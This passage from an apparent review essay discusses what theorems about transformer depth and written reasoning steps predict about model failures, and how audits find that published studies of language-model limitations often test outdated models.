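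Later proofs dealt with more practical numbers of steps. In 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that written steps let transformers do dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the same year that transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it. These are the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time, by the usual theoretical standard. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed that written steps let transformers solve inherently sequential problems, such as the five-cup game.

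Writing out intermediate steps adds no theoretical power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose a model with a two-word vocabulary writes ten words about an input of 1,000 bits. It can write only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts. A circuit with a separate part for each text can check in parallel which one the model would write, then read off the answer. This adds only two layers. If the model writes 1,000 words, the number of possible texts has 302 digits, and no realistic circuit can check them all.

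Results from 2025 and 2026 are more exact about how many steps are necessary.

- For hard-attention transformers, the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the input for parity, multiplication and finding a median, according to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026).
- *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the permitted number of steps lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before.
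- *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on how accurate any transformer can be without the content of its written steps, however developers train it. To exceed such a limit, the steps must build on one another, and the number of steps that do so has to grow with the input.

The bounds for parity and multiplication assume hard attention, which can't count, so they are less relevant to real models than they seem. As the circuit above shows, a network that can count may be able to compute parity without any steps.

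*Ceiling of a Task* also tests its predictions on problems like the cup game. Small transformers trained on these problems were always right, at every input length, when they could write out steps, and fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Open-weight reasoning models also fell to the baseline without their written reasoning. When the researchers limited the length of the reasoning, it helped less as the problems got longer. This is the best evidence that the theorems describe something real, because the same models solved the same problems with the written steps and failed without them.

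### What a network can represent and what training finds

Many disputes about these theorems mix up what a network could do with suitable parameters, what it learns in training, and what a product does with a particular prompt and settings. If no suitable parameters exist, training can't find them and no product can use them. But training may fail to find parameters that do exist, and a chatbot's failure doesn't show that there are none.

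| Task, answered immediately | Do the theorems rule it out at every length? | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | No | Models learn it imperfectly |
| Multiplying long numbers | No | Ordinary training failed in small networks, and changed training succeeded |
| Recalling a learned fact in reverse | No | Training on one order does not teach the other |
| Following a ball under five cups | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Small networks fail without written steps |

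Lack of depth can't explain the difficulty of counting a letter, since a threshold gate does almost exactly that. Merrill and Sabharwal's paper suggests that depth isn't the obstacle to multiplication either. It presents a transformer that can carry out any TC0 circuit described in its prompt, and multiplication has TC0 circuits. The difficulty that Bai and colleagues found in their small networks was in learning to multiply. Reversal is also a learning problem, since looking up A from B needs no more depth than looking up B from A.

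A transformer that can solve a problem by writing out steps may not learn to write the right ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which the model has to follow a chain of links. A single layer can do this by writing one link at a time, but other methods also earn a high reward, including some that take many unnecessary steps, so it isn't obvious which method training will select. The paper shows that rewarding only the final answer does lead the model to reason, but only with the right data. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a finding that longer reasoning on mathematical and scientific questions correlates with lower accuracy, perhaps partly because models write more about harder questions.

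### How well the proofs predicted results

The theorems were most successful in describing how writing out intermediate steps helps transformers. The main proofs about this date from 2023 and early 2024, before OpenAI released o1. Reasoning models have since improved most on tasks with many dependent steps, such as planning and linking long chains of facts. But the "Let's think step by step" prompt had already shown in 2022 that written steps help, so the proofs explained the benefit more than they predicted it.

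These theorems poorly predicted where models would fail. GPT-4 failed at three-digit products and two-step questions, which are far too short for any of the theorems to apply. Newer models have overcome several of these failures. The theorems hold for those models too, as long as their number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so having a fixed number of layers can't have been what made GPT-4 fail. A looped design, which GPT-6 Astra may have, adds depth but doesn't escape the theorems unless the number of loops grows with the input.

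Peng and colleagues call results of this kind "mere warnings" that a problem doesn't fit the architecture, and add that difficulties often start at fairly small sizes. The first claim seems right. The second is a guess that needs checking in each case, and for multiplication and short chains of facts it was wrong, or at least the difficulties had a different cause from the one they gave.

### Verdicts

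No new model can overturn a theorem, so the table scores the everyday claims that people might draw from these proofs.

| Claim and date | Condition | Verdict | Months | Cause of the change, or reason for no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers can't handle nested clauses and stacked negations, June 2019 | Immediate answer | No verdict | | No comparable test of current models |
| Transformers can't solve long, inherently sequential problems, July 2022 | Immediate answer | Persisting | 50 at the latest test | |
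| The same claim | Written reasoning | Overcome with help | 50 at most | Written steps that grow with the problem |
| Models can't combine two facts from the prompt, February 2024 | Immediate answer | Overcome, provisionally | About 23 | Unknown |

The two conclusions about sequential problems are based on *Ceiling of a Task*, which tested small transformers and open-weight models. The success with written reasoning comes from the small transformers, which the researchers trained for the task.

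The last verdict is based on Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score on two-step questions when the prompt contained the facts. It doesn't cover prompts that list many thousands of people, which is the case Peng and colleagues' theorem addresses.

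## Audits of the research literature on limitations

Unlike a theorem, an experimental result about language models can go out of date within months as new models appear, yet readers may still come across it years later in a review or news story. Three groups of researchers have examined large parts of the published research to find out what it covers and how current the tested models are.

### Counting papers

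In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Most were arXiv preprints, and the rest came from leading conferences and a journal, mainly on language technology. The team then selected the papers on limitations in two steps.

1. They kept the 64,110 papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 keywords.
2. Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion parameters, rated from 0 to 5 how much each abstract discussed the limitations of language models. The 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher counted as limitation papers.

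To check Llama's ratings, people rated 445 abstracts on the same scale. Agreement was 0.74 between Llama's ratings and theirs and 0.75 among the people themselves, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The selection therefore seems sound, although a master's student was the only person to rate 195 of the abstracts, and Llama's ratings tended to be too high.

Papers on limitations rose from about 10% of papers on language models in early 2022 to over 30% in early 2025. Reasoning ranked first only in the smaller, peer-reviewed set, although Kostikova and colleagues call it the most studied limitation. Among the preprints, which make up five sixths of the papers on limitations, reasoning came second or third, behind topics such as trustworthiness, social bias and security.

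These figures don't measure how many failures have lasted. Half of the 14,648 papers got a rating of 3, meaning they discuss one or two limitations but not as their main subject. Only 559 are entirely about limitations. Many papers study the same failure, and some offer a remedy. For example, Berglund and colleagues reported the reversal curse and Golovneva and colleagues largely fixed it in small experiments, but a count could include both papers as work on limitations. A paper also stays in the count after newer models overcome the failure it describes. Kostikova and colleagues say their numbers reflect researchers' attention, not the severity of the problems.

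The collection ends six months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so most of the papers must be about models without reasoning training.

### The gap between tested and available models

A paper can report its results correctly and still mislead readers if better models were already available. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this problem in 18,574 evaluations published from 2022 to early 2026, in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

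The comparison used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. The median gap between the tested model and the best one available was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times as large. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the gap represents roughly ten months of progress.

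The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, as the models researchers used improved at only about two thirds of the pace of the best ones. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, from May 2024.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give testing dates. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, and other assumptions change the result a great deal.

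| Test date | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 points |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 points |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 points |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 points |

The last two figures are close, so the usual delay may be nearer to a year than to 180 days. But researchers who record their test dates may be more careful in choosing a model. The median varied by field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. Since the audit concentrates on applied fields, its figures may not apply to experiments on basic abilities such as arithmetic or reversal.

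Research on those abilities can also lag behind current models. In April 2026, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* described Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 as "relatively recent" in its tests of letter counting, although all three date from 2024. The researchers reasonably used small open models to examine what happens inside the network, but their results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

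Testing an older model doesn't make a study wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a newer model. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. Outdated models therefore don't seem to explain why some papers are more pessimistic than others. The lag matters more for reported failures, because a newer model can usually do what an older one could and may succeed where the older one failed.

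The wording of conclusions makes the problem worse. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Among abstracts on models that can reason, only 2.2% state whether reasoning was on. Someone who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may have no way of knowing that the researchers tested a small model with reasoning off.

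Fewer papers combine all of these problems. Gringras and Salahshoor found that, in fields where they expected a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind, used minimal prompting or left out important settings, and generalised about AI without making that comparison.

### Delay in medical research

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the gap in time instead of capability. They collected 11,628 records dated January 2023 to June 2026 from the medical database PubMed. For each record whose title or abstract named a model, they counted the quarters from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication. This count includes the time spent on writing and peer review, which Gringras and Salahshoor tried to exclude.

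The average delay rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026. The early figure was bound to be low because ChatGPT was only a few months old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the delay would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. Medical researchers did switch to newer models, but not fast enough to stop the delay from growing.

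Randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence in medicine, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial appeared seven quarters after the release of the newest model it tested, compared with one quarter for preprints. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version precisely enough for readers to identify it.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' delay to the choice of model, not to the slowness of trials. They point out that 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updates, and that trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies. This reasoning is doubtful because leaving out abandoned models also leaves out many of the slowest trials. A two-year trial published by mid-2026 must have begun by mid-2024, often with a model that its developer has since abandoned. After this exclusion, only 22 trials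 remained in the comparison.

### What a survey of failures cites

Readers also encounter old results in surveys. In February 2026, Song and colleagues listed counting, multiplication, reversal and physical common sense among the "fundamental" failures of language models. The table shows which models some of their evidence comes from.

| Failure | Evidence in the survey | Later results |
|---|---|---|
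| Counting | GPT-4o and smaller models answering immediately; o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning | The leading models do well on similar letter tasks when they reason |
| Multiplication | Studies from 2023 and 2024 | The best models multiply four-digit numbers immediately, but fail at 15 digits |
| Reversal | GPT-3, Llama and GPT-4 | Small models still fail after ordinary training |
| Physical common sense | Printed examples from an early GPT model, Flan-T5 and Dolly | Several leading models still miss unstated practical conditions |

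Song and colleagues write that even reasoning models have trouble counting and that "robust counting remains elusive for current models". For the claim about reasoning models, they cite *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models could count how often one character occurs in a paragraph of ordinary text. Each model had five tries at every problem.

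| Model | Shorter paragraphs | Longer paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 0% |

The cited study thus includes a reasoning model that solved every problem of this kind. DeepSeek-R1's near-zero score is odd, because the same model solved 95% of the problems when it had to count a word in the shorter paragraphs. When Malek and colleagues asked o1 to count three or more different words in much longer passages, however, it solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Their results support the claim that reasoning models make mistakes when counting gets long and tedious, but not the claim that they can't count reliably at all.

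The survey also cites Fu and colleagues on counting. They published in December 2024, three months after o1-preview came out, but tested no reasoning model. They told the models to reply directly with the counts. Their result is fair for immediate answers, though the survey's summary omits that condition.

The survey correctly states that models multiply less accurately as the numbers get longer. But the studies it cites for this are from before 2025, and models have since become accurate at multiplying considerably longer numbers.

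For reversal, Song and colleagues rely on even older evidence, GPT-4's failure in 2023 to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. That question no longer works as a test, but their conclusion has held up in newer experiments with invented facts. The survey's conclusion about physical common sense has also held up, at least for practical questions like the one about the car wash, although the models in its examples are long outdated. The age of a cited model is therefore a reason to look for a retest, but not to assume that the failure has gone.

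Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature, and therefore their survey, may give too much attention to some kinds of failure and too little to others. They propose regularly updated benchmarks that keep old problems alongside new ones, so that researchers can see which failures persist.

### Claims that people remember

Informal lists of what critics got wrong can err in the opposite direction, by overrepresenting limits that were overcome. A confident prediction that a newer model proved wrong makes a good anecdote. A typical example is LeCun's claim about an object on a pushed table. A failure that persists gives people less to write about because nothing has changed. Other claims are left out because people have forgotten them, whether or not they still hold. Selection can also favour critics, as it did in the GPT-3 tests of 2020.

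Suppose critics claimed 100 limits in 2022, and a writer later remembers half of those that models have overcome, a tenth of those that persist, and none of those that were never retested.

| Outcome | Claims made | Claims the writer remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome | 40 | 20 |
| Persisting | 30 | 3 |
| Never retested | 30 | 0 |

On the writer's list, models have overcome 20 of the 23 claimed limits, or 87%. The true share is between 40% and 70%, depending on how many of the limits that nobody retested have been overcome. The list's figure would be too high even if the writer scored every remembered claim correctly.

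Publicity can also help models overcome a failure, because the answers to well-known questions end up in training text, as probably happened with "strawberry". This happens less often with obscure failures, such as the one in the Inverse Scaling Prize's Redefine task.

A fairer tally would start with claims chosen without knowledge of how they turned out. Kostikova and colleagues have published abstracts with the passages on limitations marked, which would be a good source. Researchers could draw 100 claims at random from the 2022 papers and repeat each test on current models with fresh questions. That would be much more work than an audit, because they would have to rebuild many different experiments. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but with the same method, which measures how far behind the tested models are without checking whether the conclusions still hold.
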